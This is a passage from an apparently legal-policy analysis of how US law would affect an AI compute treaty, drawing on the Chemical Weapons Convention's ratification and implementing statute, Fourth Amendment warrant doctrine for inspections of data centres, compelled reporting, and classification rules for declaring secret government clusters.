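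Tucker reported that India and Russia had begun taking steps to duplicate the American exemptions, but he did not say which ones or whether the steps led to legislation.

In condition 25, the Senate declares that it intends to consider only as treaties any agreements that limit US forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* explained that the Senate had attached this declaration to several major arms control treaties to discourage presidents from using agreements approved by simple majorities of both houses. The inferred counterpart for AI is a statement that any limit on military computing must come to the Senate as a treaty. That statement would not obviously cover a duty only to declare computing sites, since reporting a chip does not limit its use.

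### Three years from ratification to declaration

The Senate passed the implementing bill unanimously on 23 May 1997, four weeks after ratification. That November, the House put the same text into a bill imposing sanctions over Iran's missile programme. The Senate did not pass the combined bill until May 1998, and Clinton vetoed it on 23 June because he objected to the Iran sanctions. Congress then put the CWC text into a large spending bill, which he signed on 21 October.

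The CWC provisions passed without amendment. Supporters of the treaty had hoped that a conference between the two houses would soften clauses such as section 307, but the conference never took place. A disagreement over Iranian missiles delayed the statute for months, and because it was attached to larger bills, Congress did not debate its most disputed clauses separately.

The executive branch then caused a further delay. Agencies argued for eight months about who would do what, until Executive Order 13128 of 25 June 1999 settled it. The State Department became the national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW, while the Commerce Department would write the reporting rules for industry and obtain warrants for inspections. Commerce published a draft in July, and eighteen respondents commented. Its Bureau of Export Administration issued the *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*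 (1999) on 30 December as an interim rule, which took effect at once but remained open to comment. The State Department issued a separate final rule on samples and enforcement the same day. Companies had to report to Commerce by 30 March 2000, and Tucker dates the American industry declaration to early May.

Passing the statute took about 18 of the 36 months, dividing up the work took eight, writing the rules took six and collecting the data took four. An AI treaty could avoid some of this delay if Congress passed a statute naming the lead agency before the President ratified the treaty. The ten months spent on rules and data would be harder to shorten, because companies would still need rules precise enough to follow.

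The Commerce rules did not apply to the Defense and Energy departments, or to other agencies that chose to be excluded, which left those agencies to report on their own sites. Under the rules, a site was the government's if the government owned or leased it, even if a contractor ran it. But if a private company leased a government building and could decide for itself how to use it, the company had to follow the Commerce rules. Under the same definitions in an AI statute, a data centre leased whole to an intelligence agency would be a government site, and a company's own data centre on leased federal land would be a private one. The definitions would not settle how to classify a commercial building in which an agency reserves part of the capacity.

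### What the delay cost

Officials called the missing US declarations a "technical" violation, which Smithson considered a euphemism for breaking a binding treaty obligation. More than 90 members had submitted initial declarations by March 1999, though several were apparently incomplete or inaccurate. She warned that those countries could use the missing US declarations to excuse the flaws in their own.

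The OPCW had planned to inspect American factories in 1999. When the American declarations did not arrive, it moved some of those inspections to other countries, whose governments resented the extra burden on their own companies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. Tucker reported that the European states then went beyond threats and in 1999 refused further industry inspections until the United States complied. He also thought the delay had left Washington without standing to complain about Iran's late declaration, or even about more serious violations by Iran.

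The United States still complied grudgingly after the rules came out. The Commerce Department, citing a lack of money and staff, planned to host far fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted. It would not receive two teams at once or hold industry inspections within a week of each other. By 2001, officials were also restricting inspectors to narrowly defined parts of a plant, so they could not confirm that forbidden chemicals were absent. The OPCW responded by inspecting the same firms repeatedly. Tucker noted that the firms themselves had generally been willing to compromise.

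The United States kept its membership, and the treaty survived. The other members had good reasons to be patient, since they wanted the American stockpile destroyed and inspectors were already monitoring that work. China would have less reason to wait three years for American companies' declarations under an AI treaty. It could withhold its own declarations until the American ones arrived, and a three-year-old chip count would be of little use.

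### Treaty, statute or executive agreement

A president could submit an AI agreement to the Senate as a treaty, ask both houses to approve it by statute, or conclude it on his own authority as an executive agreement. Condition 25 and 22 U.S.C. § 2573(b) both bear on this choice. Section 2573(b), part of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, bars action under any Act of Congress that would oblige the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way, unless the obligation is made by treaty or Congress authorises it in further legislation.

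The table applies both texts to an agreement that does limit US armaments significantly.

| Form | Who must approve | Condition 25 | 22 U.S.C. § 2573(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Agreement approved by statute | A majority in each house | Contrary to the Senate's stated intention | Satisfied |
| Executive agreement | The President alone | Contrary to the Senate's stated intention | Probably barred |

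The two texts differ most over whether Congress may approve an agreement by statute instead of as a treaty. Section 2573(b) is law and permits this. Condition 25 opposes it but only declares what the Senate intended in 1997, and a later Senate could still vote for a statute. In 1972 both houses approved a major agreement this way, the Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union, which froze the number of missile launchers on each side. A statute also needs fewer Senate votes than a treaty, though the difference may be only seven because the Senate usually requires 60 votes to end debate. The larger advantage is that one Act could both approve the agreement and oblige companies to report, which would avoid a delay like the one after April 1997.

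An executive agreement is riskier if it limits armaments. A president might argue that § 2573(b) restricts only what he does under Acts of Congress, not what he does under his own constitutional powers. Even if he were right, he would need Congress to provide money and to impose any duties on private companies, and his successor could abandon the agreement.

It is unclear whether AI compute counts as an armament, since military and civilian data centres may hold identical chips. But the draft treaty's ban on large training runs would limit what the armed forces could build, so many senators would consider the ban militarily significant however the hardware was classified.

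An agreement only to exchange declarations would probably fall outside both texts, because it would limit nothing. The closest precedent is the memorandum that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Wyoming in September 1989, under which they exchanged data on their chemical weapons stockpiles and held trial inspections. The Senate did not vote on it. A similar agreement looks like the quickest way to get government-owned AI facilities declared, though the secrecy laws would still apply. The Wyoming memorandum also shows the risk of relying on declarations alone. Bowman reported that US intelligence officials considered the Russian data incomplete, and years of high-level talks had not resolved the discrepancies.

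### Bond and the reach of the statute

A treaty can give Congress power to legislate that an executive agreement may not. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Congress may pass a law to carry out a valid treaty even if it could not otherwise have legislated on the subject. *Bond v. United States* (2014) was a challenge to Congress's use of that power in the CWC statute.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that a friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She repeatedly spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, letterbox and doorknob, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the section of the 1998 Act that makes it a crime to use a chemical weapon. The Act defines chemical weapons broadly enough to cover almost any toxic chemical used to do harm.

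All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that courts should not read a statute as taking over the policing of ordinary local crimes from the states unless Congress has clearly said so. He therefore did not have to decide whether the treaty gave Congress that power. Justice Scalia thought that the Act plainly covered Bond and was unconstitutional for that reason. The Court left *Missouri v. Holland* in place, but three justices had shown that they wanted to narrow the treaty power.

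The decision narrowed the criminal offence, but prosecutors could still use it against terrorism and attacks that could cause mass suffering. The decision did not change the Act's rules on declarations and inspections.

*Bond* should be a minor obstacle to an AI statute. Large data centres buy chips from abroad and sell services across state lines, so Congress could regulate them under its ordinary power over commerce, with or without a treaty. Federal computing sites are easier to regulate because Congress has direct authority over federal property. Difficulties might arise with small facilities, because the draft treaty's threshold is low enough to include a state university with three ordinary servers. A court might hesitate to apply vaguely worded duties to such a university, but Congress could address this by specifying the threshold and the covered institutions in the Act.

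## Search warrants, private owners and the Fourth Amendment

Congress can oblige a private data centre's owner to file a declaration, but it has less freedom to make the owner admit inspectors. The Fourth Amendment lets judges issue warrants only on probable cause, and no treaty can override it. In 1998 Congress required a warrant for inspections of chemical plants whenever the owner refused consent. A similar rule for AI would cause little trouble for routine inspections, but it could block many challenge inspections of private sites.

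### The warrant rule for inspections

Roland Camara, a tenant in San Francisco, repeatedly turned away housing inspectors who had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to refuse. It also relaxed the probable cause standard for inspections, since a housing inspector seldom has grounds to suspect a particular flat. A judge may issue what lawyers call an administrative warrant if the city has reasonable standards for choosing buildings, such as their age or the time since the last visit. On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court extended the rule to business premises in a case about a fire inspection of a locked warehouse.

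In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm refused to admit a federal workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. Congress had authorised these inspections without warrants, but the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed one. To get it, the government would not need probable cause in the criminal sense, but it would have to show either specific evidence of a violation or that it had chosen the firm under a neutral plan.

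Routine inspections under an AI treaty would fit this rule easily. If the treaty body chose declared data centres at random, or by how many chips they held, an American official could explain the method to a judge without accusing the owner of anything. A challenge inspection follows no neutral plan, because another state picks the site on suspicion. *Barlow's* suggests that an administrative warrant might still be available if the government had specific evidence of a violation. The Senate later insisted on a criminal warrant for challenge inspections, which is probably more than the Constitution requires.

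### Could data centres be a closely regulated industry?

Courts allow officials to inspect some industries without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a search of a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars for parts, where police inspecting under a New York statute had found stolen vehicles. The Court reasoned that the trade was closely regulated, and that people who enter such a trade can expect little privacy from inspectors. The government must also have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting when, where and how far officials may search.

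The exception for closely regulated industries has stayed narrow. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. Hotels need licences and follow many regulations, but five of the nine justices held that this did not make them closely regulated. The Court had put only four industries in that category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. The police could still demand a register, but a hotel had to have the chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it was punished for refusing.

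AI data centres would almost certainly fall outside the warrant exception for closely regulated industries today. Like hotels, they follow building, fire and environmental rules, and nobody needs a federal licence to run one. Congress could change this. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said that an industry can qualify without a long history of regulation, and gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry that posed great dangers. If Congress licensed large data centres, set operating rules for them and required regular inspections, the government could argue that they resembled nuclear plants. That argument would be reasonable for a site that trains the largest models, but weak for a university with three ordinary servers.

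Even then, the exception would suit only routine inspections. In a challenge inspection a foreign government picks the place and time, so it is hard to see how a statute could limit that choice as *Burger* requires.

### The dispute over the Chemical Weapons Convention

Lawyers argued about these cases before the Senate voted on the CWC. Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a Senate subcommittee in 1996 that the treaty's inspections were unconstitutional. He drew on an analysis by the law professor John Yoo. Ronald Rotunda of the University of Illinois later raised similar objections. Pilon argued mainly against Barry Kellman, a law professor, and Edward Tanzman of Argonne National Laboratory, who had written a 1994 paper on implementing the treaty. David Koplow of Georgetown University had written about the problem in 1988, before the treaty existed, and broadly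 treated the Fourth Amendment as a limit that negotiators could plan around.

Kellman expected courts to tolerate more intrusion from inspections because, he wrote, they were meant mainly to verify that nobody was making chemical weapons, and only secondarily to punish. Pilon replied that an intrusive search without a warrant violates a person's rights whatever happens afterwards. Under *Camara*, the Fourth Amendment covers civil inspections, as Pilon said, but a judge can authorise them on much less evidence than a criminal search would need, which partly supports Kellman.

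They also disagreed about regulated industries. Tanzman thought the exception for pervasively regulated businesses could cover chemical plants, because a detailed inspection statute protects an owner's privacy much as a warrant does. He conceded the irony that an industry gained protection as the government intruded more regularly. Pilon thought the whole doctrine was pernicious. Yoo accepted it but divided the *Burger* test into five parts and concluded that the treaty failed three of them for private industry. *Patel* has since made Tanzman's position harder to defend, though chemical plants are more heavily regulated than hotels.

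Tanzman wanted Congress to forbid injunctions, because a court order stopping an inspection would put the United States in breach of the treaty. Owners would instead receive damages afterwards. Pilon objected that this turned a right to be free of unreasonable searches into a right to be paid for them. Pilon's argument was stronger, since the owner in *Barlow's* had won a court order stopping the inspections.

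Yoo suggested solving this by having a federal judge issue a warrant before each search. Pilon doubted that it would work. He warned that other countries could impose the same requirement and inspections would lose their value, so the treaty could not be both constitutional and effective. He did not discuss the treaty's own allowance for constitutional limits on challenge inspections. Congress adopted Yoo's remedy, and OPCW teams have made routine inspections of American plants since 2000, so Pilon was too pessimistic about those. His warning has not been tested for challenge inspections because no state has requested one.

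### Foreign inspectors and the Appointments Clause

Yoo's other objection rested on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which sets out how the President, the courts and the heads of departments appoint officers of the United States. He argued that the clause is meant to make everyone who exercises federal power ultimately answerable to the American people. Inspectors who search a factory under a federal statute would exercise that power, but they answer to an organisation in The Hague. Pilon agreed, adding that the people had never given Congress any power to hand to foreign officials.

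CWC inspections have a good defence against an Appointments Clause objection. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court applied the clause to people who exercise significant authority under American law, and OPCW inspectors have very little. They look around, examine records, take samples and write a report, but they cannot fine a company, close a plant or force entry. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, American officials make every coercive decision. The State Department must authorise each inspection, a government lawyer must apply for any warrant, and an American judge must issue it. An FBI agent accompanies the team. The President can also object to an individual inspector, and no court may review his decision.

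No court appears to have ruled on Yoo's argument, and it would be stronger against an AI treaty that gave inspectors more power. Inspectors who could order an operator to stop a training run or switch off its chips would be exercising authority over an American company. Congress could reduce the risk by letting inspectors recommend these steps and having an American official give the order.

### Consent first, then a warrant

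In condition 28, the Senate required the President to certify, before ratifying the treaty, that the government would obtain a warrant for any inspection to which the owner did not consent. Section 305 of the 1998 Act set out the procedure for obtaining these warrants.

The government must first ask for consent. The owner, operator, occupant or person in charge may refuse "for any reason or no reason". No warrant is needed if one of them consents. Otherwise, the government may seek a warrant from a federal magistrate judge, normally in a hearing that the owner does not attend. The type of inspection determines which warrant the judge can issue.

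| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | Administrative | Criminal |
| Main thing to prove | The site is subject to inspection, and the OPCW chose it by the agreed method | Probable cause to believe that someone has violated the Act |
| Evidence from abroad | The OPCW's basis for choosing the site | The same, and appropriate evidence or reasons from the requesting state |
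| Limit on numbers | Two a year at most kinds of site, and 20 a year nationwide for the lower-risk kinds | None |

For a routine inspection, an official swears an affidavit, and the judge must promptly issue the warrant if the affidavit contains everything the Act requires. It must show that the treaty is in force for the United States, that the site has to file reports, and that the site is open to routine inspection. It must state the purpose of the visit, its earliest and latest dates, and the areas and documents the inspectors want to see. It must also show that the visit will stay within the treaty's time limits and the Act's caps on the number of inspections. The rules for selecting a site depend on its chemicals. For the less dangerous ones, the OPCW must have picked the site randomly, with weightings for geography and for what it knows about the declared sites.

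Both caps follow limits in the treaty. For most kinds of site, a judge may not issue a warrant if the site has already had two or more routine inspections that year, so the government can force a second inspection on an unwilling owner but not a third.

Similar caps would weaken an AI treaty because a company could begin and finish a large training run between two visits. The researchers' proposals for cameras and power meters also depend on continuous monitoring, and a warrant with an end date would not authorise a camera that stays in place for years. For that, the government would need the owner's agreement or a different kind of statute.

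The Act also bars inspections from extending to research data, personnel data or prices unless the treaty requires it. This clause would need rewriting for AI. Research data is marginal at most chemical plants, but it would include nearly everything of interest in a company's training code. If an AI law copied the clause unchanged, an owner could cite it to keep inspectors away from the code unless the treaty explicitly required access.

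Owners may lawfully refuse consent, but defying a warrant is illegal and carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day. That is about $9 million a year, a minor expense for a large AI company. The threat of up to a year in prison or a court order compelling entry might be more effective.

It is unclear whether any American site has ever refused consent. No case is well known, which fits Tucker's account of chemical companies as generally willing to compromise. The Act requires the President to report each year on the number and circumstances of inspections, but the report has no separate heading for refusals or warrants. AI companies may be less cooperative because they have more valuable secrets to lose.

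### When a foreign state will not show its evidence

Suppose Congress has copied section 305 for an AI treaty. China believes that an American company is training a model above the treaty's limit at an undeclared data centre in Ohio. Its source is an employee who passes it the company's internal messages. China requests a challenge inspection, but tells the treaty body only that it has reliable information, and attaches satellite photographs of new power lines.

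The company receives written notice, which under the CWC rules must include all appropriate evidence or reasons that the requesting state has supplied. China must therefore assume that anything it submits could help the company find the employee. The company refuses consent, and a government lawyer asks a magistrate judge for a warrant. The judge could hear the request without the company present, but American officials would still see the evidence, and China fears them at least as much as it fears the company.

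The judge must decide whether there is a fair probability of finding evidence of a violation in the building. Under *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), a bare claim to have reliable information is not enough. The photographs show only that the site uses a lot of electricity, which is legal. The judge should refuse the warrant on this evidence.

American officials could try to gather the missing evidence themselves. In *Gates*, the police received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs, and they obtained a valid warrant after confirming several of its details. Officials could similarly check a company's chip purchases and electricity bills, or question its staff. Under the CWC's timetable, though, they would have less than five days. They would also be building a case against an American company at China's request, and might not try very hard.

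If the judge refused the warrant, the inspectors could not enter. If the AI treaty allowed for constitutional limits, the United States could cite that allowance, and would then have to offer China another way to settle its concern. The company might volunteer power records or let inspectors examine a sample of its chip logs, but nobody could force it to do so on the evidence China had given.

Section 305 poses a further difficulty because it requires probable cause to believe that someone has violated *the Act*. An AI statute would therefore have to prohibit private companies from doing whatever the treaty prohibited. If it bound only the government, a judge would have no violation on which to base a warrant, however strong the evidence.

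### Contractors and compensation

Section 102 of the CWC Act bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose connected with the treaty, as a condition of getting a federal contract or any other federal benefit. The government therefore can't secure easier access for inspectors by requiring consent in its contracts. Section 308 added the same protection to federal procurement law, but it lets an agency require inspections to check that a contractor is doing the work properly. An agency's own auditors can therefore enter under the contract, while foreign inspectors need the contractor's consent or a warrant.

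If Congress repeated section 102 for AI, the word "benefit" could matter as much as the rule on contracts. Companies that build data centres may want federal land, tax relief or export licences, and the government could not make any of these depend on a promise to admit treaty inspectors. Each company would be free to decide whether to make that promise, unless Congress omitted or narrowed the section.

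Section 103 covers harm caused by inspections and shifts the burden of proof to the government. A company must give a year's notice before suing in the Court of Federal Claims, and the State Department uses that year to seek redress through diplomacy. The court then weighs the value of the information, how available it already was, and whether others developed the same technology within a reasonable time after the inspection. The government cannot claim immunity. If it has to pay because of an inspector's actions, it must impose sanctions on that inspector for at least ten years.

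Congress thus gave owners the damages that Tanzman had proposed and also kept the warrants. Under a similar law for AI, the government might have to pay for model weights worth billions of dollars if an inspector leaked them, which would give officials a reason to keep inspectors away from the weights. It would also be hard to prove who was responsible for a leak, since an AI company's secrets can get out through hackers or departing staff soon after an inspection.

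### Who can object at a site that does government work

A federal agency has no Fourth Amendment right against its own government, so the National Security Agency could not use the amendment to keep inspectors out of its data centre in Utah. The contractor that runs Lawrence Livermore might have a claim over its own equipment or private offices, but not over the laboratory itself.

A cloud company that hosts an agency's work in its own building keeps its Fourth Amendment rights. The agency cannot consent to a search on the company's behalf, and if Congress repeated section 102, the agency could not obtain the company's consent through the hosting contract. The company could insist on a warrant even if the President wanted the inspection. If the company agreed to an inspection but the government objected, officials could use secrecy law, or a power like section 307, to keep the inspectors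 out.

Shared buildings complicate consent further. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's home. By the same logic, an agency that leased a hall in a data centre could probably admit inspectors only to that hall, and the company that ran the building could not admit them to halls it had leased to others. Under Section 305, consent from any one of the owner, operator or occupant is enough, which works for a factory with one firm. A data centre may have a landlord, a cloud company and hundreds of customers, so an AI statute would need to specify whose consent counts for each part of the building.

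### Compelled reports

A company has much weaker grounds for refusing to report than for refusing entry. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to demand special reports from salt producers. An agency may demand such reports if it has the legal authority, the demand is reasonably definite, and the information is relevant. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld a duty on banks to report large cash transactions.

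Companies cannot refuse on grounds of self-incrimination either, because corporations have no privilege against it. Individuals do, but *Shapiro v. United States* (1948) held that the privilege does not cover business records that the law requires them to keep. The case concerned a fruit wholesaler's sales records under wartime price controls. This required-records rule suits an AI declaration, since Congress could order every large data centre to keep a log of its chips and then require a copy.

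Under the CWC Act, an owner can refuse an inspector entry without giving a reason, but has no comparable right to refuse to file a report. Wilful failure to report can bring a civil penalty of up to $5,000, and a knowing violation can bring up to a year in prison. In return, the rules may require only the minimum information the OPCW needs, and an official who wilfully leaks a company's confidential data can go to prison for five years.

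The Fourth Amendment limits how much data a reporting law can demand. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb hand over data every month on nearly all its local hosts, because the demand was too broad. Requiring a count of chips would be far narrower, but requiring logs of every job that every customer had run would be more like the Airbnb case.

In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) thought that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect a cloud customer's usage records, such as how much computing the customer bought, because the provider already keeps them for its own business. It probably does protect content that the customer has encrypted, including training data. If the law required a provider to search that content, a court might treat the provider as a government agent, and the search would then have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. The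 provider could not safely rely on its terms of service as proof of the customer's consent, since courts disagree about whether accepting such terms gives up any privacy.

Lu also considered the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make companies speak. Courts tend to uphold a duty to disclose plain facts. They may be stricter if a provider must judge whether a customer's model is dangerous, because that judgment is partly opinion. Lu argued that forcing a provider to write software to break its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. This claim is less secure, because some scholars think purely functional code is not speech. The 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI raised the question, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled it.

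Most fields of a compute declaration fall within these legal limits. The operator knows a site's location, owner, power capacity and number of chips. The site's use is harder to declare, because a provider can report that a customer ran 5,000 chips for two months but often cannot tell what the customer was training. The draft treaty's requirement for complete training code would be easier to impose on the developer than on the cloud company that rents it the machines. Lu suggested that chips could record how much computing they had done without revealing the data, which might let a customer prove compliance while keeping its code private.

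The Supreme Court has since strengthened the protection for customers. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police looking for a bank robber had obtained two hours of a man's phone location records from Google. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though a third party held the records. It compared them to emails and documents that people store on a company's servers but still regard as their own. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concluded that the decision casts serious doubt, at least for digital information, on the old rule that people lose their right to privacy in information they share with a company.

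*Chatrie* supports Lu's view of customer content, but it should not prevent compute declarations. The majority stressed how much a person's movements reveal about private life, and it distinguished location records from the bank records and dialled numbers in the Court's earlier cases. It did not address regulatory inspections or the reports that companies file about their own property. A chip count reveals nothing about anyone's private life. An agency that rents the chips cannot invoke *Chatrie*, because the agency's objection is based on secrecy.

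The United States came close to requiring such reports in 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect the location and total computing power of large clusters, which are two of the main fields in a treaty declaration. In January 2024 the department proposed a separate rule requiring cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, along with the customers' names, addresses and means of payment. Lu thought this proposal would not have turned the companies into government agents, because they would have had to report only what they knew. But she criticised it for leaving unclear how to decide which models were dangerous.

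In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports from companies that owned or planned clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or that planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate used earlier, while the draft treaty would start at sixteen H100s. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government collect information about industries important to defence. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and it does not appear to have issued one since.

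A new administration could revive the proposal, but a statute passed for the treaty would be a firmer basis for reporting, because Congress could set the threshold itself and state that the reports were for an international body. The statute could require a cloud company to tell the Commerce Department how many chips it had reserved for an intelligence agency, if the official receiving the report had the right clearance. The Fourth Amendment would not stop the department from passing that figure on to foreign inspectors, but classification law might.

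## What US classification law allows the government to declare

A president could lawfully declare a secret AI data centre in nearly every case. Most American secrecy rules come from presidential orders, and the statutes behind them mostly punish unauthorised disclosure, so the right official can authorise a declaration. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which Congress has kept under a separate law since 1946.

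The agency that runs the data centre would need to know whether a fact is classified, who may declassify it, and who may give it to a foreign government or treaty body while it stays classified. Officials may still be able to share a fact that nobody is willing to declassify.

### Whether a fact is classified

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009), sets the rules for secrets outside the nuclear field. No president had replaced it by 17 August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, relied on it in *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (2026).

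The order sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must be owned by, produced for, or controlled by the government. It must fall into one of eight categories. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The severity of that damage determines the classification level, from Confidential ("damage") through Secret ("serious damage") to Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage").

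Official secrecy does not apply to wholly private data centres because of the second condition. But if an agency rents a hall in one, the contract may bring the figures for that hall under government control.

Several of the eight categories could cover a government cluster, including intelligence activities and methods (such as codebreaking) and scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The broadest covers the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures", which would fit the chip count of almost any military data centre. Even when information fits a category, the official must expect its disclosure to cause damage, and the order bars classification if there is significant doubt about the need for it.

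Officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of law. Under an AI treaty, they could not classify a training run just to hide that it broke the treaty's limit, but they could still classify it to protect an intelligence method.

The order's rule on compilations matters most for declarations. It lets officials classify a list of unclassified items if the list reveals a connection that the individual items do not, and that connection meets the usual tests for classification. Suppose the Army has announced the location and size of each of its data centres at different times. A rival could add up the figures but could not know whether the Army had announced every site. A treaty declaration would confirm that the list was complete, and an official could reasonably classify the list for that reason alone.

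Waiting for classification to expire would not help, because the chips would be obsolete by then. If the classifying official cannot set an earlier date for declassification, classification normally lasts ten years and can last twenty-five.

### Who may declassify it

The power to declassify usually stays with the agency that classified the information (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Under the order, the official who classified the information can declassify it, as can that official's successor or supervisor, or someone to whom the agency has delegated the power. The State Department could therefore compile a national declaration but could not clear another agency's figures for release. The Director of National Intelligence can declassify information about intelligence sources, methods and activities after consulting the agency it came from.

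The President can overrule all of them. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced his control over classified information mainly to his constitutional role as commander in chief. In July 2026 President Trump said that Bill Pulte, the acting Director of National Intelligence, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). The order gives the Director less power, because it limits him to intelligence matters and requires him to consult. A president can delegate more of his own authority, but the separate law on nuclear information would still apply.

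In exceptional cases, the order also allows an agency head to release information that still meets the tests for classification, if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. If a treaty gave the United States China's figures in return, there would be a reasonable argument for using this power.

Declassification is poorly suited to a treaty because it removes the information's protection against every country, not just the treaty partners. It is also hard to undo. To reclassify information after its public release, an agency head must show, among other things, that the government can recover it without drawing undue attention, which would be impossible for a chip count in a published declaration.

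### Sharing a fact that stays secret

The White House order lets one agency give another agency's classified information to a foreign government if a statute or the President directs it to do so, or if the originating agency consents. The order counts an international organisation of governments as a foreign government, so an AI treaty body could receive a classified declaration.

Classified military information is also subject to the National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1). The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *National Policy and Procedures for the Disclosure of Classified Military Information* describes NDP-1 as the criteria, limits and interagency mechanisms for releasing this information abroad. A document released by the CIA traces the policy to a 1958 presidential directive and a 1971 national security memorandum, and describes its objective as national self-interest.

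The government gives the full text only to officials who need it, but the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) sets out the criteria. A disclosure must meet all five:

1. It is consistent with US foreign policy towards the recipient.
2. It is consistent with US military and security objectives.
3. The recipient will protect the information substantially as well as the United States does.
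4. The United States gains at least as much as the information is worth.
5. The disclosure contains only what its purpose requires.

The recipient must also agree to limit access to people with a security clearance from their own government, report leaks promptly, and get written American permission before passing the information to a third country.

Officials wrote these rules with allies in mind. An exchange of declarations with China could meet the fourth criterion, since the directive gives a quid pro quo as an example of a sufficient benefit, but China probably could not meet the third. A treaty body with strict security might have a better chance of meeting it, but would probably want to show declarations to its members.

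The Secretary of Defense, the Deputy Secretary and an interagency committee can each grant exceptions to the policy. It therefore keeps a base commander from declaring a site on his own initiative but does not prevent the government as a whole from doing so.

Under US disclosure policy, defence officials must work out how much classified information an agreement would require, and get approval to disclose it, before they discuss the agreement with foreigners. They need the same advance approval for any proposal that could eventually lead to disclosure, because the policy aims to avoid giving a false impression that the United States is willing to share. An American negotiator therefore could not properly offer to list the chips at a secret base before getting this approval. The first secrecy review would take place before the treaty was signed, and a second when officials released the actual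 figures.

The directive is more than thirty years old and some details may have changed, but the policy behind it is still in use, and an Air Force purchasing rule, *Foreign Disclosure*, refers staff to NDP-1. The directive leaves nuclear information to the Atomic Energy Act and national intelligence to the intelligence director.

### Statutes that an order cannot remove

A president could quickly rewrite Executive Order 13526. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes that Congress has let the executive branch set much of the policy on classified information. But Congress has legislated in a few areas, and an executive order cannot change those laws.

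| Statute | What it protects | Does it forbid a treaty declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. § 3024(i) | Intelligence sources and methods | No, if the Director of National Intelligence authorises it |
| 50 U.S.C. § 3605 | The organisation, functions and activities of the National Security Agency (NSA) | No, it only protects the agency against compelled disclosure |
| 50 U.S.C. § 783 | Classified information that an official might give to a foreign government | Only if neither the President nor the agency head has approved |
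| Atomic Energy Act | Restricted Data, meaning nuclear weapons information and some related data | Yes, unless the government declassifies it or makes a special agreement |

Section 3024(i) requires the Director of National Intelligence to protect sources and methods from unauthorised disclosure. Agencies mostly cite it when they refuse public requests for information. *CIA v. Sims* (1985) gave them broad discretion to do so, even for details that look harmless but might help someone identify a source. The Director therefore has a strong reason to refuse a declaration, but still makes the decision, subject to the President.

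Section 3605 provides that no law shall be read as *requiring* disclosure of the activities of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, whether or not the information is classified. If an AI statute required "every agency" to report its chips, the NSA could argue that it was exempt. Congress could counter that argument by naming the NSA in the statute. The President could also order the agency to report, because section 3605 does not stop it from disclosing anything voluntarily or on his instructions.

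Another statute, 50 U.S.C. § 3047, would apply if the treaty body belonged to the United Nations system. The President would have to certify that the body had procedures to protect sources and methods before it received US intelligence information, much as condition 5 required for the OPCW. The President could waive this requirement.

The Atomic Energy Act is the real prohibition. Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear materials that fuel them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. No official has to classify it. The information is secret from the moment it exists, until the government finds that publishing it would cause no undue risk. To share it with another country while it stays secret, the United States needs an agreement for cooperation, which the President must approve and Congress has time to review.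 (Some lawyers would argue that the President's constitutional powers let him disclose it anyway, but no court has settled the point.)

Congress added a provision in 1994 that allows the government to share Restricted Data to verify a treaty. The provision covers cooperation with "another nation", so it does not clearly extend to an international agency with inspectors from dozens of countries. The United States would probably need new legislation to give Restricted Data to an AI treaty body.

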